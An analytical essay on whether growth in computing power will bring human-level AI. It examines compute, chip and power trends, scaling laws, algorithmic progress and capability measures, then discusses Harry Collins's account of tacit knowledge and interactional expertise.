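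Even that quarter overstates economic progress, since faster chips tend to cost more. Measuring chip performance per dollar separates progress from spending more cleanly. *Trends in AI* puts growth in the cost of training at 3.5 times a year and growth in chip performance per dollar at 1.49 times. Multiplied together, they give 5.2, close to the fivefold growth in training compute. Over four years at these rates, spending rises 150-fold and the computing power that a dollar buys rises about fivefold. A developer with a fixed budget would get about five times as much training compute, instead of several hundred times as much. By this reckoning, spending accounts for roughly three quarters of the growth. The split is approximate because the cost trend covers a longer period than the chip figure, which starts in 2023.

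Chips are clearly still improving. An improvement of 1.49 times a year means a doubling every 1.7 years, slightly faster than the two years Moore gave for transistors. But progress has been as uneven as in the record Tuomi examined. Performance per dollar was almost flat until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

Data on whole machines show the same trend. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that, in a dataset of 500 systems from 2019 to 2025, the performance of the leading ones grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, their hardware cost by 1.9 and their power needs by 2.0. Performance per dollar improved by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, and rising cost accounts for about 70% of the growth. The dataset covers perhaps 10 to 20% of the world's AI computing capacity, so it is better evidence about the largest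 machines than about the total. Since training compute grew faster than the machines' performance, much of the difference must come from running them for longer.

That can't go on indefinitely, because a developer who waits can start with better chips and better algorithms. Suppose that a model must be ready on a fixed date and that its developer uses the technology available when training starts. If technology improves by a factor *g* each year, a run of *L* years achieves an amount proportional to *L* × *g*<sup>−*L*</sup>. This is largest when

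*L* = 1 / ln(*g*)

Epoch AI assumes that hardware improves by a factor of 1.35 a year and algorithms by a factor of three, which makes *g* about 4.05 and the best run length 8.6 months. It expects training runs to reach this length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. After that, developers would have to add chips even faster to keep up the fivefold pace.

### Electricity, chips and capital in 2026

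Pilz and colleagues expected electricity to be the main constraint. If their trends continue, the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 will contain two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power. That is as much as nine nuclear reactors supply, and more than any existing industrial site uses. The leading machine in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, needed about 0.3 gigawatts.

Builders have so far stayed ahead of that trend. Colossus had 200,000 Nvidia chips of the H100 generation, and *Trends in AI* puts its successor, Colossus 2, at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. That is a 7.5-fold increase in under two years, compared with about sixfold at most under the trend. The largest sites now draw close to a gigawatt, and companies can build one in about two years. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that AI computing worldwide draws tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York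 state.

The supply of AI chips is also still growing, though more slowly than before. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, compared with about six times in 2023. Growth may be slowing further, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Broadcom, another supplier, makes AI chips called TPUs with Google. The computing power of its TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, as reported in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

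Producing more AI chips requires more high-bandwidth memory as well as more processors, because a processor does no calculations while it waits for data. This memory consists of stacked memory chips mounted right next to the processor. The total rate at which the world's AI chips can read from it has so far grown by a factor of about 4.1 a year, according to a March 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

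Money may limit growth in computing power more than any of these components. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's output. This spending now takes up most of the operating profits of the hyperscalers, the large cloud companies doing most of the building. As of June 2026, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, which means they would have to borrow, raise money or draw on savings to keep increasing it. Demand for AI chips has also outgrown supply, raising their rental price by about 30% in 2026. A dollar spent renting the same chip now buys less computing than before, the opposite of what Kurzweil's curve leads people to expect.

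### Whether the growth lasts until 2030

*Trends in AI* says that current trends appear set to continue through 2030, which is plausible. A $200 billion supercomputer would cost only a fifth of what companies already spend on AI infrastructure in a year. Pilz and colleagues thought that chip production and investment could probably keep up, and that developers could get around the power limit by spreading a training run over several sites.

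The leading developers also have room to grow faster than the industry as a whole. At the end of 2025, the five with the most compute together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing capacity, and OpenAI used only 10 to 15%. OpenAI's data centre capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 1.9 in 2025. It internally forecast "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027 and planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times what it spent in 2025. Fast-growing revenue makes plans like these easier to finance. Anthropic's annualised revenue went from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

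Sevilla and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis by Lohn and Musser, which concluded that the growth rate of training compute at the time was unsustainable and might already be falling. Lohn and Musser were extrapolating the 3.4-month doubling, equivalent to more than elevenfold growth a year. They were right that this rate could not last, but training compute kept growing fivefold a year.

Five more years at that pace would be difficult, however. If training compute grew fivefold a year from Grok 4 in 2025, a training run in 2030 would take about 1.6 × 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP. The supercomputer that Pilz and colleagues project for that year would perform 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP a second, so nine months at full theoretical speed would yield 4.7 × 10<sup>29</sup>, less than a third of what the trend requires. Real training runs fall well short of full speed. Developers would therefore need to combine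 several such machines, build much larger ones, or switch to less precise arithmetic, which chips can do faster.

The record computing power of a single data centre has lately doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI, so larger machines are possible. Meta's Hyperion, a future site that *Trends in AI* highlights for its size, should reach 3.7 million H100 equivalents by January 2028, about 2.5 times the size of Colossus 2. Hyperion alone would not maintain the seven-month doubling, but another site could overtake it before then.

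A stronger reason to expect slowing is that the leading developers cannot keep increasing their share of the world's AI computing capacity indefinitely. Epoch AI gives the example of two companies that together start with 20% of that capacity and expand a third faster than everyone else. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. After that, they can grow only about as fast as the whole industry, so keeping their earlier pace would require the industry to speed up. Quadrupling compute every year would then mean more than doubling capital spending every year, even with better chips. If spending is $1 trillion in 2027, doubling it each year brings it to $8 trillion in 2030, nearly 8% of current world output. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically. The philosopher Toby Ord also expects growth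 to slow appreciably from 2027, according to a 2026 discussion of his work on the Effective Altruism Forum.

The case for slowing seems stronger for the end of the decade, even if the next year or two stay on trend. Computing power would still increase, since developers would keep the chips they own and new chips would keep improving. But the wait on premise 4 could become much longer. In the earlier example, human-level AI needed 2,000 times the training compute of a leading model, which would take 4.7 years to reach at fivefold annual growth. It would take more than eight years at 2.5-fold annual growth, the rate at which sales of new computing capacity are growing. If budgets stopped rising and only chip performance per dollar improved, it would take about 19 years. Better algorithms would shorten all these waits by reducing the compute needed for the same result.

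## Whether more computing power makes AI systems more capable

The best-known argument for premise 2, that capability rises with computing power, is a two-page essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that make use of computation beat everything else "by a large margin". Sutton attributed this to Moore's law in its extended sense, in which computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper. Over the few years of a typical research project, computing power looks fixed, so researchers try to improve their programs by building in what people know about the problem. This works until someone overtakes them by running a simpler method on a much faster computer.

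Sutton gave four examples. Most chess researchers had tried to program an understanding of the game, and they were dismayed when Deep Blue beat Kasparov mainly by searching through enormous numbers of moves. Search also succeeded in Go twenty years later, once programs combined it with learning from games against themselves. In the 1970s, statistical methods for speech recognition outperformed programs that relied on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract, and deep learning later did better still with even less built-in knowledge. Computer vision programs used to look for edges and simple solid shapes, but neural networks that learn from examples have replaced those methods.

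Sutton's claim applies only to search and learning methods, not to every program run on a faster computer, and people had to invent the versions that worked. He gave no rate at which capability grows and no date for human-level AI. His examples also have fairly quick and easy tests of success, such as a won game or a correctly transcribed word, which a program can repeat millions of times. When success takes months to show, as in Cotra's example of running a company, extra computing power is harder to turn into learning.

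Chess also shows how much computing power each improvement takes. A January 2018 blog post from CITP, Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, charts the strength of chess programs since the 1980s on the Elo scale, where a player rated 100 points above another should win 64% of the time. Ratings rose in a nearly straight line for over 30 years while computing power grew exponentially, so each equal gain in rating required multiplying the computing power. The post describes this as sharply diminishing returns. But a gain of 400 Elo points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Whether returns diminish therefore depends partly on the scale, and the same problem arises with language models.

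### Scaling laws

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its prediction error, called the loss, is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. A loss of 3 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 5%.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how this loss falls as models grow. They trained networks with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights on up to 23 billion tokens of web pages. When they divided the available compute *C* in the best way between larger models and more training, the loss followed a power law:

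*L* = (*C*<sub>0</sub> / *C*)<sup>0.05</sup>

*C*<sub>0</sub> is a constant that depends on how the text is split into tokens. Using ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10<sup>−0.05</sup>, or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. A loss of 3 would fall to 2.67, and the typical probability of the right token would rise from 5.0% to 6.9%. Halving the loss takes about a million (2<sup>20</sup>) times as much compute. That would take almost nine years if training compute grew fivefold a year, and 40 years if it doubled every two years.

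The shape of the network hardly mattered. A network with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend ending, but noted that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put that limit into the formula. After training more than 400 models, they proposed

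*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*<sup>*α*</sup> + *B* / *D*<sup>*β*</sup>

*N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for having a limited number of weights, and the third for training on a limited amount of text. *A* and *B* set the size of these penalties, and the exponents *α* and *β* set how fast they shrink as *N* and *D* grow. Training takes about 6*ND* FLOP, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more text.

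Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using most of any increase in compute to enlarge the model. With ten times the compute, they would have made the model 5.5 times larger and used 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and the amount of text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. It used the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, more than seven points higher than Gopher.

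But the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (*Chinchilla Scaling*, 2024) recovered 240 of the results by reading the colours of the dots on a chart, and found that the published formula didn't fit them well. Hoffmann's team had rounded the exponents, and a mistake in the settings had made their fitting program stop too early. The team also reported confidence intervals so narrow that justifying them would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

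| Fit | *E* | *A* | *α* | *B* | *β* | Best number of tokens per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.69 | 406 | 0.339 | 411 | 0.285 | About 70 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 482 | 0.348 | 2,085 | 0.366 | About 20 |

The corrected fit agrees with the 20 tokens per weight that Hoffmann's team used to train Chinchilla. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) then found in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* that the weight counts in the original paper were ambiguous by up to 15.2%, but the ratio stayed near 20 whichever count they used.

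*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) compares an exponent of 0.057 for Kaplan with 0.155 to 0.178 for Chinchilla. Part of the gap arises because Kaplan's team left some of the weights out when counting compute. Kaplan's exponent also applies to the whole loss, while Chinchilla's applies only to the part above *E*. By the corrected formula, ten times Chinchilla's compute would remove about a third of the loss above *E*, but the total would fall only from 1.97 to 1.92, less than 3%. The 11% drop in Kaplan's formula can't continue indefinitely, because less and less of the loss can still be removed.

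### What a lower loss says about abilities

The corrected formula gives Gopher a loss of about 2.00 and Chinchilla 1.97. The losses differ by little more than 1%, but Chinchilla scored more than seven points higher on the exam. The loss is an average over every token in a text, and many tokens are easy to predict, so an ability that affects only a few tokens barely changes it.

An ability can also appear quite suddenly while the loss falls smoothly. Suppose a calculation takes ten steps and every step must be right. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time will get fewer than 3% of these calculations right. At 90% per step, it will get 35% of them right.

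Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined results on 46 language tasks to see how often the loss predicted scores. They found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 tasks (39%). On the others, scores jumped, fluctuated, showed no trend or got worse as the loss fell. Small changes to the test also affected the pattern. On one set of common-sense questions, scores rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in another that used a different number of answer choices.

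These results are less damaging to premise 2 than they might seem. Scores can rise overall even if they rise irregularly, and one task showed no trend because the models tested had losses that were too similar. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews later work and reports that better-chosen measures remove some, but not all, of the irregularity. It also cites evidence that loss tracks capability as long as the training text stays the same. But nobody can predict a particular ability from the loss curve. A forecaster may know almost exactly how much ten times the compute will reduce the loss without knowing whether the resulting model can run a company or recognise sarcasm.

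### Better algorithms and better data

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less training compute is needed each year to reach the same capability. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) used text prediction results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed halved about every eight months, although growth in compute had contributed even more to progress. Later estimates are mostly higher and use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Ho, Denain and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combined 38 of them. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) examines how much less compute later developers needed to match existing models, and the analysis it describes as most intuitive gives a yearly reduction of 16- to 60-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood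 driver of AI progress* reviews these studies, lists an overall guess of 20-fold for MIRI's, and adds its author's own best guess.

| Estimate | Yearly reduction in the compute required | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.8-fold | 1.8 to 5.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI, best guess | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |

The ranges are this wide because few developers publish their training compute and because benchmarks don't stay useful for long. Small choices also change the estimates a lot. Ho, Denain and colleagues needed to know how much capability rises with extra compute when the training method stays the same, and could measure this only on three families of Meta's Llama models. The estimated yearly reduction is fourfold, fivefold or twentyfold, depending on the family.

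"Algorithmic" may also be the wrong word for these efficiency gains. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold yearly gain would make the later model about a million times more efficient, but their designs aren't that different. The Epoch AI review suggests that much of the gain came from better training data, including text written by other models. DistilBERT, for example, learned from a larger model's output and kept 97% of that model's performance with 3% of the training compute. Estimates of efficiency usually leave out the compute used to train the larger model.

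Some of the gain from better algorithms also depends on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. According to Epoch AI's account, the transformer was 6.3 times more efficient in these experiments at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. Extrapolated to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, the modern transformer's advantage exceeds 20,000-fold, and most of it comes from the switch to the transformer and the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. The experiments stopped at roughly a hundred-thousandth of that compute, so the figure is very uncertain. If it is even roughly right, a developer with no extra compute would have missed most of this algorithmic progress.

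Text could also run short. At 20 tokens per weight, a training run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP needs about 41 trillion tokens, roughly 1,800 times as many as Kaplan's team had. A run of 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP needs 1.8 quadrillion, about 45 times as many as the smaller run. People won't write 45 times more text just because data centres get bigger, but developers can have models generate text, or train models on something other than predicting text.

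### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems whose answers can be checked, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. It is part of post-training, which follows pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Since about September 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to produce reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer.

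This increases the compute needed for each answer. The model with 100 billion weights in the earlier example uses 200 billion FLOP per token, so a 500-token answer takes 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP. If the same model writes 50,000 tokens of working, it uses 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, a hundred times as much inference compute, without any further training. Benchmark scores therefore depend partly on how long testers let a model work. Premise 2 now covers at least two kinds of compute, training and inference, and more of one can make up for a lack of the other.

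### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, is the hard case for premise 2. The exact figures are uncertain, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-5 was clearly more capable, scoring 2.65 on the scale that Ho, Denain and colleagues built, compared with 2.09 for GPT-4.5 and 1.60 for GPT-4.

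Until reasoning models arrived, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Epoch AI estimates that the new post-training methods cut the pre-training needed for a given performance roughly tenfold. In its illustration, a developer who had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same result with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments and time, and its competitors were catching up.

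GPT-4.5's results modestly support scaling, despite the model's poor reputation. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI considered it worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow used Meta's Llama 3 models to estimate how scores rise with pre-training compute. GPT-4.5, which had ten times the pre-training compute of GPT-4, was on the trend or slightly above it. Figures from Ho, Denain and colleagues are fairly consistent with this. By their average estimate, ten times the compute adds 0.39 units of capability, and GPT-4.5 scored 0.49 above GPT-4. The support is only modest because two years of better algorithms should also have raised the score, and the estimate leaves little of the gain for them.

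By the same figures, if GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, it used less than ten times as much as GPT-4. A larger training run would then account for at most 0.39 of GPT-5's 1.05-unit lead over GPT-4. The rest, at least three fifths of the lead, must have come from better methods, better data and longer reasoning.

A defender of premise 2 can reply that OpenAI's total compute use was still rising. Its spending on compute for research and development went from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs or serving users. The new methods probably wouldn't have been ready without those experiments. This is a good reply, but it switches from the compute used to train one model to all the compute the company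 used, and the fivefold yearly growth in training compute doesn't apply to that total.

Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training had been growing so fast that it would soon take up much of the budget. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, but its training compute isn't public, so the prediction remains untested.

### How fast capability has risen

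The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the method of Ho, Denain and colleagues with different units. Every model has a capability *c* and every benchmark a difficulty *d* and a slope *α*. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

score = *σ*(*α*(*c* − *d*))

where *σ* is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 100%. A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. Since many models have taken several of the same tests, a computer can fit all of these numbers at once, and so compare models that never took the same test.

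Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives GPT-4, from March 2023, an index score of 125.8 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives that model 167. The top score rose by about 10 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and has risen by about 16 a year since. Ho, Denain and colleagues dated the acceleration to April 2024, when progress roughly doubled from 0.35 to 0.69 of their units a year. Their finding is suggestive rather than conclusive, because their method for detecting accelerations gave false alarms 38% of the time on simulated data.

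Larger training runs can't easily explain the acceleration in capability, because the training compute of the best models was growing unusually slowly at the time. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute. The models with the most training compute were often not the best ones.

On this scale too, each equal gain in capability requires multiplying training compute by the same factor. With the training method unchanged, that factor is nearly 400 for a gain of one unit, roughly the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. If training compute grows fivefold a year, that growth adds about 0.27 units a year, about half the overall trend of 0.55 that Ho, Denain and colleagues measured. If compute grows only 2.5-fold a year, it adds 0.15 units.

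A unit of capability is hard to picture, so many forecasters, including the AI Futures Project, prefer task length. The usual source is METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, with a doubling every 89 days since 2024. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that their capability scores predict these horizons fairly well. Linear growth in the scores corresponds to exponential growth in the horizons, as with the chess ratings. Combining their two fits implies that ten times the training compute, with nothing else changed, makes the horizon about four times longer.

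METR has become more cautious about these measurements. In March 2026, it corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May, it warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so it gives Claude Mythos Preview's horizon only as "at least 16 hours". In June, it described its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust. METR's horizons therefore can't show whether progress sped up or slowed down in 2026.

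High benchmark scores also don't guarantee good performance at work. Ho, Denain and colleagues point out that many benchmarks are unrealistic, that some contain many errors, and that their own selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Developers can also train models to do well on the tests. According to the Epoch AI review, this inflates estimates of progress only slightly, because models carry over some of what they learn to other tasks. That may be right for programming, where the tests resemble the work, but there is much less reason to believe it for professions that depend on social understanding.

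### What kind of cause compute is

Compute alone isn't sufficient for capability, since Gopher and Chinchilla used the same amount with different results. Some minimum is necessary, because nobody has found a way to train anything like GPT-4 with the computers of 2010. Above that minimum, compute is one of several inputs whose effects multiply. Researchers call the product of training compute and efficiency "effective compute". If training compute grows fivefold in a year and efficiency tenfold, effective compute grows fiftyfold.

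Premise 2 is therefore true if developers have methods and data that can use the extra compute. But a forecast that counts compute alone leaves out what may be the larger factor, and also the less certain one. In the earlier example, human-level AI needed 2,000 times the training compute of a leading model. The wait in years then depends on both growth rates:

| Yearly growth in training compute | Efficiency doubles each year | Efficiency grows tenfold | Efficiency grows fiftyfold |
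|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| 2.5-fold | 4.7 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Fivefold | 3.3 | 1.9 | 1.4 |

The figure of 2,000 is still only an assumption, and the top row is probably too optimistic. Without more compute, developers would run fewer experiments and miss the efficiency gains that appear only at larger scale.

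## What Collins means by social understanding

Premise 3 is that the abilities machines gain from computing power will include social understanding. Whether that is plausible depends on what social understanding is, and Collins has worked on versions of that question since the early 1970s. His first published paper was about how scientists learned to build a new kind of laser, which he thought was more like learning a language than collecting pieces of information. A referee told him that he was writing about tacit knowledge, the philosopher Michael Polanyi's term for what people know but haven't put into words.

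### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins admits that his earlier writings did not distinguish between three kinds of tacit knowledge. The three are easy to confuse because they feel the same to a learner, who has to spend time with people who already have the knowledge. Most skills also involve all three.

Relational tacit knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". The laser builders had a good deal of it. One scientist might keep a trick secret, and another might leave out a detail because he didn't realize a visitor needed it. Somebody could write all of this down, at least a bit at a time.

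Somatic tacit knowledge concerns what the body can do. Cyclists balance without being able to say how. But scientists can study the mechanics of balancing, and engineers can build a machine that does it, so in principle this knowledge can be made explicit too.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a social group. Chicago Reference, describing Collins's book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, points out that cycling in traffic also requires this knowledge, because a cyclist has to know what a driver's glance means and who goes first when the rules don't settle it. These conventions vary between places. An engineer can copy a skill that stays the same, but here the group decides what counts as doing it properly, and its standards change over time. Collins thinks that people keep up by taking part in the group, and that nobody knows how to make a machine do that.

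A passage in Knowledge Problem's *New Work on Tacit Knowledge* calls traffic conventions "unknowable to any entity but humans". That looks too strong now that driverless taxis carry passengers through ordinary traffic in several American cities. Collins says, more carefully, that nobody can make collective knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee". He means that small steps from what people know today won't get there, though some genius might explain it tomorrow.

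His other examples show that a skill that looks purely physical can have a collective part. Machines can do most of a master baker's work, but somebody still has to judge how far a loaf can depart from the ideal and be acceptable. A martial artist could win by hitting the opponent over the head with a baseball bat, but that wouldn't be a right move, and nothing in the fighter's body determines that. *Personal or Collective Knowledge* (Taber, 2013), a review of Collins's book, explains the underlying idea that society holds the knowledge and connects people's brains much as a brain connects its neurons.

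### Salutes and greetings

Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch drew a related distinction between kinds of action in their 1998 book *The Shape of Actions*. An action is mimeomorphic if repeating the same movement reproduces the act. A military salute is mimeomorphic because anyone who copies the arm movement exactly has copied the salute, and a robot could do so without knowing what an army is.

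In a polimorphic action, the movement has to change with the setting. People greet each other with a nod, a handshake, a kiss or a few words, depending on who they are and when they last met. Someone who greeted a colleague the same way five times in an hour would seem to be joking or unwell. The same movement can also perform different actions, since a raised arm may be a greeting, a vote or an attempt to stop a taxi. A recording of the movements is not enough to reproduce the action, because the right movement depends on what the people present will take it to mean.

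The two kinds of action are often mixed. The arm movement of a salute is mimeomorphic, but a soldier also has to judge when a salute would look like mockery. In *Expertise Revisited I* (2015), Collins and his Cardiff colleague Robert Evans apply the distinction to work. In theory, people could divide a job into mimeomorphic actions and follow strict rules without understanding one another. Collins and Evans think this works much less often than people used to believe.

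### Repair

When somebody mutters, the listener usually works out the missing words from context, without asking and often without noticing. Collins calls this repair. People also do it for machines, and Collins (2021) argues in *The science of artificial intelligence and its critics* that this makes machines seem better than they are.

Collins's example is a pocket calculator. To convert his height of 69 inches to centimetres, he types in 69 × 2.54 and gets 175.26. He is exactly that tall for at most a fraction of a second, because his height changes as he breathes and with the state of his hair. He reads the answer as 175 without thinking about it, because he knows what people want when they ask how tall someone is. Collins counts this as part of being good at arithmetic, so he denies that the calculator is better at arithmetic than he is. Most people would probably call only the multiplication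 arithmetic, but his point holds either way, because the useful answer came from the calculator and a person together, and the person's contribution was easy to miss.

He makes a similar point about AlphaZero, the program that taught itself to play chess and Go better than any human. He wrote that a person sitting down to a game in April 2020 would first have made small talk about how the opponent was getting on in the coronavirus crisis. AlphaZero would have had to do the same to show social understanding. A programmer could easily add an opening line about the news, but that wouldn't help much if the opponent replied that her father was in hospital. The ability Collins has in mind also includes knowing when not to chat, since tournament players are supposed to keep quiet.

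### Learning a practice by talking about it

Collins did not think a machine would need a body to take part in a group and get collective knowledge as people do. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that computers could not be intelligent without one. Collins sided with Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher who answered Dreyfus with the case of Madeleine, a woman described by the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She had been severely disabled from birth but had learned to speak fluently through conversation. Collins still thought that computers could not be intelligent, because nobody could socialise them.

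This argument led to the idea of interactional expertise, which is fluency in the language of a practice without the ability to carry it out. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work itself. Managers of large technical projects rely heavily on interactional expertise, and so do reviewers of scientific papers. Collins (2016), in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, takes the idea to an extreme by imagining someone who has been blind and in a wheelchair since birth and who spends years talking with tennis players. He suggests that, in principle, all this talk could give them as good an understanding of the game as a lifelong player has. He calls this a bold conjecture, and he and Evans now think it needs modifying because some conditions present from birth affect how the brain develops.

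The conjecture is only about individuals, because if nobody played tennis, there would be no tennis talk to learn from. Collins once made the same point about lions, which don't use chairs. A group of talking lions would have no word for chairs, but a lion cub that could talk and grew up among people would learn what a chair is.

Collins had acquired this kind of expertise himself over years of travelling to conferences with the physicists who search for gravitational waves, faint ripples in space. In 2000 he had a heated argument with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, an American project that was building two detectors with arms four kilometres long. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already cut unwanted noise to the level required, so the longer arms would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a way of increasing the laser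 light that the full-size detectors would depend on. It hadn't, so he asked whether power recycling might produce noise of its own. Barish said "Of course", but he considered that noise a matter for engineers. Collins was drawing on the criticisms of a disaffected LIGO scientist, but he had to understand them well enough to know what to ask next.

*Clarifying interactional and contributory expertise* (2014) calls the distinction between these two kinds of expertise fruitful but finds "substantial inconsistencies and unnecessary vagueness" in how Collins and Evans use it.

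### Passing as a physicist

Collins and his colleagues test for interactional expertise with the imitation game, the parlour game on which Alan Turing based his test. A judge puts written questions to two hidden people, one who belongs to a certain group and one who pretends to, and tries to tell them apart.

Collins took the test himself. A gravitational-wave physicist emailed seven technical questions to him and to another physicist in the field. Nine more physicists then read both sets of answers, knowing one set came from Collins. Seven couldn't tell which was his, and two thought he was the physicist. *Faking it for physicists* (2006), a news report, said he had "fooled" the panel, but he insists it was a demonstration of real understanding and not a hoax.

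The conditions helped him, because the organisers banned mathematical and personal questions, such as what his PhD supervisor used to wear, and edited the answers to remove signs of personal style. The test was also a single comparison between two people. Still, none of the nine expert judges identified him.

By 2015 Collins was going to only about one meeting a year, and he wanted to know how much he had forgotten. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes a more elaborate test with eight new questions. Nine people answered them, and each marker scored every answer from 1 ("does not know GW physics") to 4 ("knows GW physics"), so a person's total from one marker could range from 8 to 32.

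| Who answered | Marks from 4 gravitational-wave physicists | Marks from 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marks from 2 other social scientists | Marks from Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |
| 3 astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |

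To the specialists, Collins looked much more like one of them than the astronomers did, although the astronomers worked in the same department as the gravitational-wave physicists. The social scientists with no connection to the subject gave everyone roughly the same mark. The choice of judge therefore matters a great deal, as it also does when machines pass for human in front of inexperienced judges. But the numbers are small, and two physicists from another university who marked the answers later disagreed with each other. One gave the specialists 25 and Collins 19, and the other gave them 19 and 17.

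Another experiment tested whether blind and sighted people could pass as each other. Collins expected the blind to do better, because they spend their lives talking with the sighted, while most sighted people rarely talk with the blind. They did, by 86% to 13%. He and Evans had expected to find the limit of what people can learn from talk alone, and were surprised not to. *Experiments with interactional expertise* reports a similar pattern in other small tests, including some on colour blindness.

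This design has a weakness because the judges write their own questions. If blind judges asked harder ones, sighted pretenders would fail more often even if both groups were equally good at pretending. Arsal, Suss and colleagues avoided this in *The Modified Imitation Game* (2021) by giving everyone the same task. Eight blind and eight sighted people described what they think about when crossing a street, once truthfully and once while imitating the other group. Different people then judged the transcripts one at a time. Arsal and colleagues also corrected a statistical error in the earlier study, which had treated several results from the same person as independent. They still found evidence that people pick up a group's tacit knowledge through immersion.

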